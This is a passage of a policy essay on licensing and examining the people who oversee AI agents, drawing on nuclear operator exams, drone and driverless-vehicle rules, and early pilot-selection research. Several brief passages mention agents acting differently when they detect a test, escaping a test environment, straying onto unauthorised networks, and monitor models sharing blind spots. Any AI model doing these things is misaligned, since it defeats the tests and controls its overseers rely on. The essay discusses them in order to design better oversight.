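INPO accredits programmes to what it calls a standard of excellence, which is separate from the NRC's legal requirements, so a company that loses accreditation has not necessarily broken the law. The NRC looks into the reasons and can then inspect the plant or issue an order. This arrangement would be sensible for AI, because an industry body could raise its standard as practice improved without persuading a legislature each time, and the regulator could still act against the worst companies.

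### Six years of government examinations

The NRC left training to the companies but tested their operators itself. A rule published a few days before the Peach Bottom shutdown required every operator to pass an NRC-run requalification examination, with a written part and an operating test, during each six-year licence. From 1988 the NRC used the results to judge the company's training programme as well as the operator.

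The NRC's *Renewal of Licenses and Requalification Requirements for Licensed Operators* (1994) reports that the pass rate for individuals rose from 83% to 91% by fiscal year 1991. The NRC found ten of the first 79 programmes it evaluated unsatisfactory, or about 13%, compared with six of the next 120, or 5%. The pass rates don't show whether operators became more competent or companies learned what the examiners wanted. Some of the failures were still clearly worth finding, because two-thirds of the unsatisfactory programmes had significant problems with emergency procedures, and some companies had changed those procedures without retraining their operators.

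Many operators hated the examinations. One shift supervisor called the week "worse than the year I spent in Vietnam". Company executives and NRC staff feared that good operators would leave. According to one industry comment, companies commonly formed crews from people whose licences were about to expire so that they could sit the test together, which meant the NRC was examining teams that did not normally work together.

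In late 1991, NRC examiners and the companies' own evaluators assessed the same crews independently, and their results agreed. The NRC concluded that it was largely duplicating the companies' work, and that weak programmes explained most of individual operators' serious failings. It ended the routine examinations in March 1994 and moved its staff to inspecting the companies' programmes, normally at least once every two years. It expected its annual costs to fall from $2.85 million to $1.4 million. It kept the power to examine operators again if it lost confidence in a company.

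Vermont objected that the NRC had found the poor programme at the Vermont Yankee plant only because it ran the examinations. The NRC replied that the new inspections would have found it too. Illinois doubted that companies would keep up their standards without independent testing, and proposed combining inspections with a test of all operators every six years.

Inspectors' later findings partly support the two states. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 95-24* (1995) summarises more than 50 inspections. Some simulator tests included critical tasks that were impossible to fail, and other tasks amounted to pushing one button. At some plants the examinations tested only memory, the same complaint Forrest Remick had made twenty years earlier, and some companies reused so many questions that operators could have practised the answers. One plant that normally ran with two reactor operators used three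 on some of its examination crews to finish testing with fewer scenarios. The NRC did not consider these problems serious enough to resume its own examinations.

The NRC's inspectors were well placed to recognise a test that was too easy, because the agency had run such examinations itself for six years. An AI regulator that began with inspections would not have that experience. It could confirm that a company examined its overseers every year but might not be able to tell whether passing showed competence.

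The NRC also continued to examine newcomers. Its *Initial Licensed Operator Examination Requirements* of 1999 allowed companies to prepare and grade the written exams for new operators, but those operators still needed a government licence. The nuclear record therefore supports inspecting organisations as well as individuals, but it offers little evidence of what would happen if a regulator dropped the individual licence.

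### Drones and driverless vehicles

Automation has pushed American drone rules towards licensing the company instead of the pilot. Under Part 107, the FAA's 2016 rules, a commercial drone pilot must pass a written knowledge test but needs no flight test. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that the pilot or an observer must normally keep the drone in sight. Holding one person responsible is reasonable for one small aircraft nearby, but less so when a delivery company has dozens of drones beyond the horizon and software does most of the flying.

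The proposed Part 108, published in August 2025, covers those longer flights and makes the operator, usually a company, responsible. According to the training firm Pilot Institute, each company would have to appoint an operations supervisor with final authority over safety and security, who could qualify through training, experience or expertise. Autonomy Global's *FAA's Proposed Part 108 Rule* calls this a radical shift from licensing individual pilots to training that the company runs for each role.

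Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the final rule was still under White House review on 3 December 2026, four days before its legal deadline. There are no accident figures from flights under Part 108, so it isn't yet known whether making the company responsible is safer. The rule is still an example of a regulator changing its approach once one person no longer controls one machine. This was also true of AI agents by November 2026, when Anthropic ran a thousand of them without a researcher directing the proof.

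Britain and Germany both have laws for vehicles that drive with nobody on board responsible for the driving, but they treat the people in the control centre differently. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the company that oversees such journeys needs an operator's licence, with conditions on its repute, its finances and its ability to do the job competently. The Act itself sets no qualification for the employee watching the screen.

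Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can deactivate the vehicle remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes. A 2022 ordinance sets the supervisor's qualifications, which include a technical education in a relevant field and training on the system. The vehicle's keeper must make sure that a qualified person fills the role.

The German rule gives an inspector something to check on the first day, but it has the same weakness as requiring reactor operators to hold degrees. The British rule would let a company choose an experienced bus dispatcher with no degree, who might make better decisions than a graduate when a driverless bus stops across a tram line. It would also let a careless company choose whoever was cheapest, unless the licensing authority looked closely at how the company selects and trains people.

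### Versions for frontier AI

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligent AI, proposes three state licences. A developer would need a training licence for any model that takes more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations to train, and would have to submit plans for reducing risks and shutting the system down. Data centres and cloud companies would need a compute licence if their capacity exceeded $10^{17}$ operations per second. Anyone building an application on a licensed model would need an application licence, which they would get automatically if the application did not make the model significantly more capable.

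The compute threshold is low. A data centre running at the threshold of $10^{17}$ operations per second would need $10^{8}$ seconds, or just over three years, to train a model that required the training licence. The scheme would therefore cover many sites that could not train a frontier model in any useful time. But it sets no competence standard for anyone's staff. A hospital could apparently buy a licensed application and assign an untrained clerk to oversee it without breaking any of the proposed rules.

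*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, would certify that a developer meets a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that their customers cause by misusing their models. Several certifying bodies would compete for developers, with safeguards meant to stop them from doing so by being lenient. These bodies would also need auditors, and someone would have to check that the auditors were competent.

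Ball argues most persuasively for regulating the company instead of the model. Developers update their models almost weekly, and legal thresholds based on training compute missed the first reasoning models, which gained much of their ability from further training after the main run. A rule for the company still applies when its models change, and it can cover models that the company uses only internally. The same argument applies to a deployer, whose AI agents may change several times before one employee's certificate expires.

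However, Ball's proposal covers developers. Its possible safeguards, such as securing models against attack and monitoring for illicit requests, would do little about an honest customer who runs agents badly. The legal protection might even give developers less reason to care what their customers do, unless the certifier checked how developers screened and monitored those customers.

Some AI laboratories already decide who may use their most dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, launched in February 2026, lets security professionals verify their identity to use its models for sensitive defensive work, and lets companies request access for whole teams. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, announced in April 2026, gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model not on general release, so they could find and repair flaws in important software.

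As announced, these programmes covered who the users were and what they wanted the model for, but did not require a test of how well someone could direct the model or notice that it had gone wrong. A laboratory choosing partners may well consider a security team's record, but a good record of finding software flaws by hand does not prove that the team can supervise an agent that finds them. A genuine security tester could pass every identity check and still let an agent attack a network that the client never agreed to have tested.

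The laboratories could add a competence check more easily than a government could, because they control access, see some of what users do, and can withdraw permission the same day. A short exercise in stopping an agent that strays outside its assigned network would be suitable. But a laboratory earns money from access, so it has a reason to keep the exercise easy.

### Staff standards and small firms

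Critics can fairly object that under an organisational licence, someone still has to judge individual competence. The company has to decide which employees are competent, and the inspector has to decide whether the company judged them well. If nobody can write a good examination for AI overseers, a company's training department probably can't either.

The reply is that the company has an easier task than a national examiner, who needs a test that works for everyone and stays valid for years. The company only needs to know whether its own staff can oversee its own billing agents this month. It can plant errors in its own data, study its own incidents and revise the test when the model changes. This argument is persuasive for narrow jobs with visible mistakes, but less so for loan decisions, where neither the company nor the inspector reviewing its test would know the right answers.

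The NRC's findings from 1995 also suggest that a regulator should not let the company alone decide how hard the test is. The regulator could set a few tasks that every overseer must perform, such as stopping the system and restoring a safe state, and test a random sample of staff on them. The company would decide the rest of the test and have to explain its choices.

Licensing can also shut out small firms. Unlike a utility with a nuclear plant, a firm of five people that uses AI agents for bookkeeping cannot afford a training department. Ball similarly warns that a fixed threshold for regulated models will eventually cover smaller developers that may be unable to comply.

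Voluntary certification avoids an outright ban, but it would still favour large companies if they could more easily afford the certificate that brings legal protection. Small firms could instead pay a licensed company to oversee their agents, much as the owner of three driverless vans might pay a licensed operator in Britain. This would keep them in business, but they would depend on a larger company that might also be a competitor.

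It makes more sense to base exemptions from licensing on what a firm's agents can do without a person's approval than on the firm's size. A size threshold would be simpler, but two people can direct a thousand agents. A bookkeeping firm whose agents only draft invoices for someone to check and send could do without a licence, while a two-person firm whose agents can move clients' money would need one.

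## Making safety independent of the operator, or waiting

Critics who expect little from certification suggest two alternatives. Some want engineers to build dangerous systems so that they stay safe whoever is in charge. A bookkeeping firm whose agents can only draft invoices, for example, doesn't need a very good overseer. Others would keep a system out of use until somebody can show that people are able to run it.

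### Reactors that don't need their operators

American regulators have licensed reactor operators individually since the 1950s. In March 2026 the NRC (2026) announced Part 53, its first new rules for initial reactor licensing since 1989. They took effect on 29 April, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Companies can still apply under the old rules, but if they choose Part 53 and prove that their plant can get through accidents without human help, its operators do not need individual licences.

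The rule calls such a plant a "self-reliant-mitigation facility". Its text, in the eCFR's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), sets five conditions. They depend on the idea of a credited action, which is one that the safety analysis counts on. If the analysis assumes that somebody will open a valve within ten minutes, opening the valve is a credited action. The company must demonstrate that:

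1. the plant meets its safety limits without any credited human action to control an accident;
2. a risk assessment, which works through what could go wrong and how likely it is, gives the same result;
3. the plan that divides work between people and machinery leaves no safety function dependent on a credited human action;
4. no credible human mistake can disable the safety features, and no credible equipment failure would force somebody to work them by hand;
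5. the extra layers of protection don't need any important human action either.

One of the safety limits is that a person standing at the edge of the plant's exclusion area must not receive a dose above 25 rem in any two-hour period after a release of radioactive material begins.

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. At Three Mile Island, the crew cut back emergency cooling that had started automatically. A plant like that would have failed a test of whether it could withstand its operators' mistakes, even though it could have passed a test of whether it needed their help in the first minutes. A company applying under Part 53 has to consider people who do the wrong thing as well as people who do nothing.

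The company can support its design with analysis, test programmes, prototypes, operating experience or a combination of these. Except for design-basis accidents, which engineers use to specify the main safety equipment, the analysis must not rely on a single safeguard, "no matter how robust". The company must also keep the plant within the five conditions for as long as the plant operates.

### What the operators still have to do

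People still monitor the reactor at all times, though not necessarily from the site, and they must be able to shut it down immediately from wherever they are. The company must make sure they can interpret the plant's data, judge an emergency, send out maintenance crews and notify the authorities. An engineer or someone with similar qualifications must be available to help with situations that the procedures and training don't cover.

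These operators work under a general licence, which the rule itself grants to anyone employed in the job. The table compares the general licence with the individual licence that Part 53 keeps for other plants.

| | Individual licence | General licence |
|---|---|---|
| How a person gets it | Applies to the NRC, which decides | Takes the job and qualifies in the company's programme |
| How long it lasts | Six years, if the person stays in the job | As long as the person has the job |
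| First examination | The NRC approves each examination beforehand | The company examines under a programme the NRC has approved |
| Retesting | At least every 24 months | At an interval set in the approved programme |
| Who can waive the first examination | The NRC | The company, within its approved programme |

The general licence is therefore closer to licensing the organisation than to abolishing qualifications. The company must still follow the systems approach to training, and trainees must handle the controls of the plant or a realistic simulator. Anyone who fails a requalification examination must stop work until they have retrained and passed. The NRC may attend the examinations, receives a list of the operators every year, and can suspend an individual's general licence for misconduct.

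The NRC has since proposed going further for microreactors, which are small enough to build whole in a factory. Its proposed Part 57 would let applicants design them for remote or autonomous operation, and Power Magazine reports that one licensed operator might oversee a whole fleet. The draft in the Federal Register (2026) still has a separate licensing scheme for "operator-dependent facilities".

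Part 53 makes operators easier to approve in exchange for stricter approval of the plant. Orrick expects the NRC to scrutinise each company's safety analysis more closely (*NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors*, 2026). Perkins Coie adds that the first applicants will have no precedents to follow (*NRC Finalizes a New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors*). There is no operating record under the rule yet, so nobody knows whether the safety analyses will prove right.

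The NRC can attempt this because engineers can calculate how a reactor will behave when something fails, which nobody can yet do for an AI agent. A regulator that copied Part 53 for AI would still need experts to judge the system instead of the person, which is easier only if they understand what makes the system safe.

### How oversight can excuse a bad system

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, objects to relying on overseers for a different reason. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies and found that people appear unable to do the overseeing expected of them, and that the policies therefore legitimize faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing their problems.

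Suppose a city wants to buy software that flags families for investigation by child protection officers. Critics say it makes too many mistakes. The city replies that an officer will review every flag, which satisfies the law and most of the council. The officer has forty flags a day and little information besides the software's score, so she accepts nearly all of them. When the city wrongly investigates a family, the vendor can say that its product only gave advice, and the city can blame the officer. Without the promise of review, the council might have refused to buy the software.

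The Wisconsin Supreme Court reasoned in a similar way in 2016, when it let judges consider a commercial risk score at sentencing, partly because they would keep discretion over the sentence. That discretion protects defendants only if judges can tell when a score is wrong.

Green wants an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that people can oversee it as the agency proposes. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. Testing the software alone would not be enough, because it wouldn't show what officers do with its scores. Green doesn't conclude that governments should let the algorithm decide without a reviewer.

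If Green is right, a certificate could make matters worse, since "a certified officer reviews every flag" is a more convincing excuse than "an officer reviews every flag". A certificate also wouldn't give the officer more time. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Green on reviewers with tight schedules and many cases.

But Green's claim about what people can do, the first flaw he describes, won't hold equally for every task. Experiments on overseers give it a good deal of support when the task is to spot a wrong judgement, but an overseer who only has to halt agents that are deleting files may do well. Green's survey is about government decisions on people, so it is only indirect evidence about supervising software agents.

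### Accountability instead of a human in the loop

Financial regulators have also begun to doubt the value of a "human in the loop", a person who has to approve a system's decisions or can step in before they take effect. In May 2026, officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, suggested that it was more important to retain overall accountability than to keep a human in the loop (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*).

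This would answer part of Green's complaint. If a bank's executives are responsible for losses regardless of who was overseeing the system, they gain nothing by hiring a reviewer to take the blame. They might spend the money on limits in the software instead. But accountability works mainly through fear of the consequences, and an executive who can't tell whether a system is safe may take the risk in good faith. Accountability is also a poor remedy for harm that no bank could pay for.

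Some of the danger in finance is also beyond any one overseer's control. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in November that autonomous systems could amplify market swings when many of them respond to similar information. For example, if trading agents at twenty banks all read the same bad news and sell, each bank's overseer might approve what looks like a sensible sale, but the combined sales could cause a crash. Better training for the overseers would not help much, because none of them can see what the other banks' agents are doing.

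A safeguard could cover the whole market. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) reported in July that the Bank was looking at ways to cut off AI trading in an emergency. Stock exchanges already have a simple version. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index during most of the trading day automatically halts share trading for 15 minutes, so nobody has to recognise a panic or have the nerve to act on it. A kill switch that a person must decide to press depends more on that person's competence, and would need drills like any other emergency control.

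### The argument for waiting

Where engineers can't make a system safe whoever runs it, the case for delay goes like this:

1. If a system could do serious harm when run badly, nobody should deploy it unless it is safe whoever runs it or the deployer can show that its people are competent to run it.
2. This system could do serious harm when run badly, and it is not safe whoever runs it.
3. The deployer can't show that its people are competent to run it.
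4. Therefore nobody should deploy it yet.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. Green accepts something close to this argument for government algorithms. Under his proposal, agencies may not adopt an algorithm until they have evidence about the people overseeing it. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, puts a similar burden of proof on developers. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably.

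In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not passed. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. In November, Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, according to that month's Reason magazine article "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI". Both bans go further than the argument above, which supports stopping companies from deploying a system but not from building or studying it.

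Premise 1 is the easiest to attack because it leaves out what happens while everyone waits. Suppose a hospital's software finds some brain bleeds that its radiologists miss. The hospital can't prove that the radiologists will catch the software's errors, but switching it off would leave those bleeds undiscovered. Delay is much easier to defend when the system is replacing something that already works fairly well, or when its worst failure would be far worse than anything the old method could cause.

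Premise 3 also needs care, because if "show" means indisputable proof, the premise will be true of nearly every new system. A deployer might reasonably show competence at stopping a system before it can show competence at catching subtle errors. Whether that is enough depends on how much damage a subtle error can do before anyone notices it.

### Where the first experience comes from

The main objection to waiting is that people become competent to operate a system by operating it. If nobody may run it until somebody is competent, nobody will ever become competent. A hospital that insisted on proof of competence would have stopped Philippe Mouret's first keyhole gallbladder removal.

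The reply is that people can gain experience where mistakes do limited damage. Mouret could switch to an ordinary operation at any point. American rules confine test flights to open water or thinly populated areas with light air traffic, so a pilot can learn how a new aeroplane behaves while putting few people on the ground at risk. Research and test reactors have long been a separate category in American licensing, and the NRC (2024) groups them apart from power plants.

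The US government is trying to produce such experience faster. A Department of Energy pilot programme has selected 11 advanced reactor projects and aims to start at least three test reactors by 4 July 2026, according to Perkins Coie. Hogan Lovells reports that the NRC has also proposed letting companies cite earlier government authorisations and tests when they apply for a commercial licence. A test reactor could then help to qualify the commercial plant that follows it.

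A developer can do something similar by releasing a model in stages, first to its own staff, then to a few organisations (as in Anthropic's Project Glasswing), then to everyone. But a staged release produces competent operators only if somebody records what the early users did and what went wrong. Otherwise the developer learns only that nothing terrible happened, and the next group of users can't learn from the earlier ones.

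Small trials also miss some dangers. A bank testing one trading agent would not see what happens when twenty of them sell at once. A trial also stays limited only if its boundaries hold. A test aeroplane leaves its test area only if a pilot or a fault takes it out, whereas an agent with internet access might find its own way out. People who favour an outright ban can argue that no trial of a superintelligent system would be small enough. That is a serious argument about any system that might escape its test environment, but a weak reason to delay a trial of billing agents on a copy of a hospital's records.

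Given this reply, a sensible supporter of delay should ask for operation to expand in stages, rather than for a ban on all operation. A regulator could forbid each larger stage until the previous one had produced the evidence needed to proceed. The regulator would have to decide in advance what evidence counts, because a developer with customers waiting will be inclined to read any results as favourable.

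### Showing that an AI system doesn't need its overseer

Anthropic's second formalisation run finished without a researcher directing the proof, but this is only evidence that the work can be completed that way. To prove that safety doesn't depend on the overseer, a company would have to show what happens when the overseer is absent or makes things worse.

The easiest case is a system with hard limits outside the model. Suppose a company's agents pay its suppliers. The bank blocks payments to new accounts and limits the total to £5,000 a day. Every morning, separate software compares the payments with the company's orders and freezes the account if they don't match. If the overseer approves everything the agents suggest, the company can lose up to £5,000, plus up to another £5,000 for each day the comparison fails to catch the problem. An inspector can work this out without knowing anything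 about the model, and the figure stays the same when the developer updates the model.

The inspector should then look for human mistakes that would break the limits, as Part 53 requires. An overseer in a hurry might let the agents edit the orders, which would allow false payments to match false orders. If she can do that from her own screen, the system still depends on her judgement. The company could give that power to someone else, but the system would then depend on that person. It is safer if the agents' software cannot edit orders.

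Without hard limits, the company needs trials to find out whether safety depends on the overseer. It could run the agents on a copy of its systems with nobody watching, then with an overseer who approves everything, and then with one who gives plausible but wrong instructions. It could also let a copy of the system carry on without the overseer each time she steps in during her ordinary work, to see whether the software would have contained the problem. If even one copy causes serious harm, the company still needs her.

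This is slow when failures are rare. To be 95% confident that serious harm happens in fewer than one job in 100,000, a company needs about 300,000 independent jobs without any. Unlike a reactor, software can be run through that many test jobs. But the tests are good evidence only if they resemble the real work and the agents don't behave differently when they detect a test. The company would also have to repeat the tests when the model changed.

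Several layers of software may also fail together. If a second copy of the same model checks the agents' commands, it may miss the same problems the agents miss. The company should switch off the layers one at a time and see whether the others still prevent serious harm.

The main problem with loan decisions is that a lender doesn't find out when it has wrongly rejected an applicant, and neither a spending limit on the agents nor a second check solves this. The lender could approve a small random sample of the people its system would reject and see how many repay. Some of these loans would go bad, and the results would take a year or more to arrive. Until then, the lender would have no good evidence that it had a competent overseer or could do without one.

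## Can competence be measured before there are recognised experts?

If a lender approves a few applicants its system would reject, it can use the results both to train and to test the person overseeing the system. Without those results, she could do the job for ten years and still be guessing whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein came to expertise from different directions. Kahneman studied errors of judgement, and Klein studied fire commanders and nurses whose quick decisions were usually good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that skilled judgement develops only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for people to predict what happens next from what they can observe, and they need long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Fire commanders have both, since burning buildings give recognisable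 warnings and commanders soon find out whether they read them correctly. Stock pickers get plenty of practice, but hardly anything they can observe predicts which shares will beat the market. Kahneman and Klein also warned that people can feel just as confident when neither condition holds, so an examiner learns little by asking candidates how sure they are.

Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of a doctor who seemed gifted at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He was infecting them himself, because he examined their tongues with his fingers and didn't wash his hands. An overseer who halts agents whenever she feels uneasy has a milder form of this problem, because she never finds out what a halted agent would have done and can count every halt as a disaster averted.

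Some studies found experts excellent, while others found them little better than novices. In *Competence in Experts* (1992), James Shanteau, another psychologist, argued that much depends on the task. He lists chess masters, weather forecasters, livestock judges and test pilots among the experts who do well, and parole officers, court judges and stockbrokers among those who do badly. Doctors and nurses appear on both lists. The table applies some of his conditions to two kinds of AI oversight.

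| Experts do better when | Overseeing coding agents | Overseeing an AI system that assesses loans |
|---|---|---|
| The thing they judge stays the same | Rarely, because models change often | For as long as the lender keeps the same system |
| They judge objects, not human behaviour | Partly: code is an object, but agents behave | No, they judge whether a person will repay |
| The task repeats | Partly | Yes |
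| They get feedback | Soon for crashes, late for security holes | Not for rejected applicants |
| They can split the problem into parts | Usually | To some extent |

On this reading, people can probably become skilled at catching coding mistakes that soon break something. Years of reviewing rejected loans may teach them very little, in which case there would be no experts for an examination to identify. An overseer may also be better at some tasks than others. Reading finished code is closer to livestock judging, while predicting what an agent will do next is closer to a parole officer's work, so an examiner should test the two skills separately.

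### What the US Army guessed in 1917

An examiner may know that a skill can develop but not how to recognise it. The US Army had this problem with pilots when the United States entered the First World War in April 1917. Damos (2007), in *Foundations of Military Pilot Selection Systems*, reports that the Army had only 26 fully qualified aviators. It had to choose among thousands of volunteers, and hardly anyone knew what made a good pilot.

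Medical examiners spun candidates in a revolving chair and timed how long their eyes kept flickering afterwards, because they reasonably assumed that a pilot needed a normal sense of balance. But the flickering diminishes in people who spin often, so an acrobat could look abnormal. About 30% of applicants failed some part of the medical examination, and 50% to 60% failed the selection process overall.

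Psychologists meanwhile assembled 23 other tests that they thought "promised a priori to be indicative of aptitude for flying". In one, an examiner fired a revolver out of the candidate's sight and recorded how the shot affected the candidate's pulse, breathing and arithmetic. They tried the tests on 75 cadets in June 1917 but obtained flying records for only 25 of them, according to *A Summary of the Technical Pilot Selection Literature* (Damos, 2011).

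A larger trial followed in the spring of 1918. George Stratton and V.A.C. Henmon gave nine tests to 150 cadets and instructors at each of two airfields. At each field, 50 had high ratings from the officers in charge of training, 50 had low ratings and 50 were of unknown ability. The table gives the correlations between some of the tests and the ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

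| Test | Correlation with rated flying ability |
|---|---|
| Reaction to being startled | .26 |
| Noticing a slow tilt | .26 |
| Mental Alertness Test, a kind of intelligence test | .23 |
| Simple reaction time | Not significant |
| Judging where a curving path will lead | Not significant |

A correlation of .26 accounts for about 7% of the variation in the ratings. Even that figure is probably too high, because Stratton and Henmon deliberately included many very good and very bad cadets, which makes a test look more accurate than it would be with an ordinary intake of cadets.

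Henmon also reported a correlation of .7 for four tests combined, including the three with correlations between .23 and .26. If those three were unrelated to one another, their combined correlation would be only about .43. Most of the rest would have had to come from the fourth test, a questionnaire about athletic interests. Henmon gave it a correlation of .6 but did not say where the data came from.

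The Mental Alertness Test correlated .50 with success in ground school, where cadets had classes but didn't fly, and only .3 with flying. A written examination for AI overseers may have the same weakness and mainly identify people who do well in written examinations.

The war ended before the Army could use several of the tests it had approved, and the Army then abandoned most of this research. A later test that imitated flying did better. The candidate sat with a control stick, and probably a rudder bar, and responded to a series of signals. Among 1,394 students who started training between 1925 and 1931, about 74% of the fastest group graduated, compared with 14% of the slowest.

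Viteles's *The Aircraft Pilot* reviewed American research from 1940 to 1944 and also found support for tests of coordination. Some other plausible measures failed. For example, the time a student spent in the early stages of training was not closely or consistently related to later success, and even a reliable interview added little to cheap paper tests.

These tests were meant to predict who would learn to fly, which is easier to check than competence on the job. The researchers still needed a measure of success to compare the test results with, and mostly used graduation and instructors' ratings. One of them, H. M. Johnson, noticed that a flying school had rated 85% of its cadets within five points of each other on a scale from 0 to 100. If instructors could hardly tell their students apart, no test could predict the differences between them.

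### How far flight examiners agreed

Twenty years later, Johnson and Boots (1943) studied the ratings themselves in *Analysis of Ratings in the Preliminary Phase of the C.A.A. Training Program*. They used records from the spring of 1939 for 178 students who had never flown before. Instructors had rated every manoeuvre in every lesson from 1 to 5, so one student could collect more than 1,500 ratings. At the end, a government inspector tested each student and gave a single percentage grade, with 70 as the pass mark.

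The inspectors' grades correlated only weakly with the instructors' ratings. Even when Johnson and Boots used only the ratings from the last two hours of instruction, the highest correlation was .33. The inspectors' grades fell in a narrow range, from 70 to 95, which made a high correlation harder to reach. Instructors' ratings from the first and last stages of the course correlated better with each other, at .54, but instructors may have stuck to their first impressions.

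Johnson and Boots could not tell whether the inspectors or the instructors were at fault. *An Analysis of Inspector Ratings of Check Flights* (Festinger, Kogan and colleagues, 1946) compared inspectors with one another. In a project run in 1943 and 1944, each of 143 Navy students took two check flights, with a different inspector each time. The correlation between the two overall grades was .26.

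Suppose each inspector fails the quarter of students he judges weakest. If grades follow a bell curve and the correlation between grades on the two flights is .26, a student who fails the first flight has only about a 36% chance of failing the second, compared with 25% for a student picked at random.

The inspectors differed in how strict they were and in what they noticed. One failed 21 of his 24 students, while another failed 12 of 57. The students came from different schools, which may explain some of that gap. Eight inspectors recorded the error "slips" on every type of turn and another never recorded it, which is harder to explain.

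The correlation was low partly because parts of the students' flying varied a good deal between flights, as cameras in the aircraft showed. But when Festinger and colleagues averaged the inspectors' grades across about twenty manoeuvres, the median correlation between pairs of inspectors rose from .32 to .52. An examiner of AI overseers could easily do the same by grading many small decisions instead of giving one overall impression.

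Unreliable ratings can also make a good test look bad. If $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation that two perfect measurements would have, and $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are the reliabilities of the test and the rating, then the correlation that researchers can expect to observe is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}$$

If the rating has a reliability of .26, even a perfect test of flying skill would correlate with it at only $\sqrt{.26}$, or about .51. Nobody knows how reliable the 1918 ratings were, so this formula can't show that the Army's tests were better than their correlations suggest. But if a company compares a new test for overseers with their managers' opinions and finds a weak correlation, the reason may be that the opinions are unreliable.

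An article from AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, describes another study in which the examiner's grade on the final flight test correlated weakly with the ratings of both the instructor and a separate check pilot. The best predictor of passing was the instructor's opinion when the student first flew alone, typically after eight hours of lessons. An official guide did not solve the problem either. According to *Improved Controls Needed Over Private Pilot Licensing* (1976), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, many examiners said their tests did not comply with the guide they were using.

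All these inspectors knew how to fly, but they disagreed because they watched for different things and had different ideas of what was good enough. A regulator that asked each of the ten best operators of AI agents to grade candidates would probably have the same problem.

### Building a test from incidents

Researchers responded by looking for more specific things to grade. In the early 1940s J. G. Jenkins, who led the civil aviation authority's pilot research, considered the lack of a job analysis one of the biggest failings of the 1917 effort. John Flanagan, who became head of the Army's new psychological research agency in 1941, had a practical reason to want one, because the recorded reasons for failing student pilots were often too vague to show what to test. His staff reviewed the reasons instructors and check pilots had given for removing 1,000 students from flight training, and many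 were stock phrases such as "inadequate sense of sustentation".

Some of the reports, however, described exactly what a student had done. Flanagan later called these events critical incidents and set out the method in *The Critical Incident Technique* (1954). Researchers first agree on the purpose of the job. They then ask people who have watched the work to describe specific occasions when someone's actions clearly helped or harmed that purpose. They sort the incidents into kinds of behaviour, which the examination then covers.

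Gordon (1949) applied this thinking to airline pilots in *Development of standard flight-check for airline transport rating based on critical requirements*. After a trial with airlines, Nagay (1950) revised the flight check in *Revisions of standard flight-check for airline transport rating based on airline tryout*.

*Development of an Objective Proficiency Check for Private Pilot Certification* (Ericksen, 1951) describes a version for private pilots, developed under Flanagan's direction. The researchers began with every accident report from 1947 that involved a student or private pilot, and noted what the pilot had done wrong and during which part of the flight. They built 13 exercises from situations a private pilot might meet, such as landing at an unfamiliar airfield or working out his position after getting lost. The check pilot took readings during the flight instead of relying on a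 general impression afterwards.

In the main trial, 25 students took the test after 20 hours of training and again after 40. Their two sets of objective scores agreed significantly, but the check pilots' subjective grades did not. This is good evidence for recording specific actions, though the group was small. Ericksen recommended checking the test's validity against the students' later accident records.

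This method is attractive for AI because witnesses only need to describe what happened, not agree on the best way to run agents. Suppose several companies report that an overseer approved a command after reading only the agent's harmless-sounding description of it. An examiner can turn that into an exercise in which some descriptions don't match their commands. The method is much weaker for mistakes that nobody notices, such as the wrongly rejected loan, because there are no witnesses to ask.

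### Scoring people without an answer key

Even a good exercise is hard to mark if nobody knows the right answers. David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed a partial solution in *Empirical Assessment of Expertise* (2003). They reasoned that an expert must be able to tell different cases apart and must also give the same answer when the same case comes up again. Their index is named after them and the statistician William Cochran, who had suggested a similar ratio in 1943. It divides the first ability by the lack of the second:

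$$\text{CWS} = \frac{\text{discrimination}}{\text{inconsistency}}$$

Suppose two overseers rate how risky four agent outputs are, from 0 to 10. A week later they rate the same outputs again, mixed in with others so that they are less likely to remember their first ratings.

| Output | Priya, first and second rating | Quentin, first and second rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3 | 4, 6 |
| 2 | 4, 4 | 5, 3 |
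| 3 | 6, 8 | 6, 6 |
| 4 | 9, 9 | 5, 7 |

Discrimination is the variance of a person's average ratings for the four outputs, multiplied by the number of times they rated each one. Priya's averages are 2, 4, 7 and 9, so her discrimination is 19.3. Inconsistency is the average variance between ratings of the same output, and hers is 1.0. Dividing discrimination by inconsistency gives her an index of 19.3. Quentin's discrimination is 1.8 and his inconsistency is 1.5, so his index is 1.2. With enough cases, someone who rated at random would score about 1.

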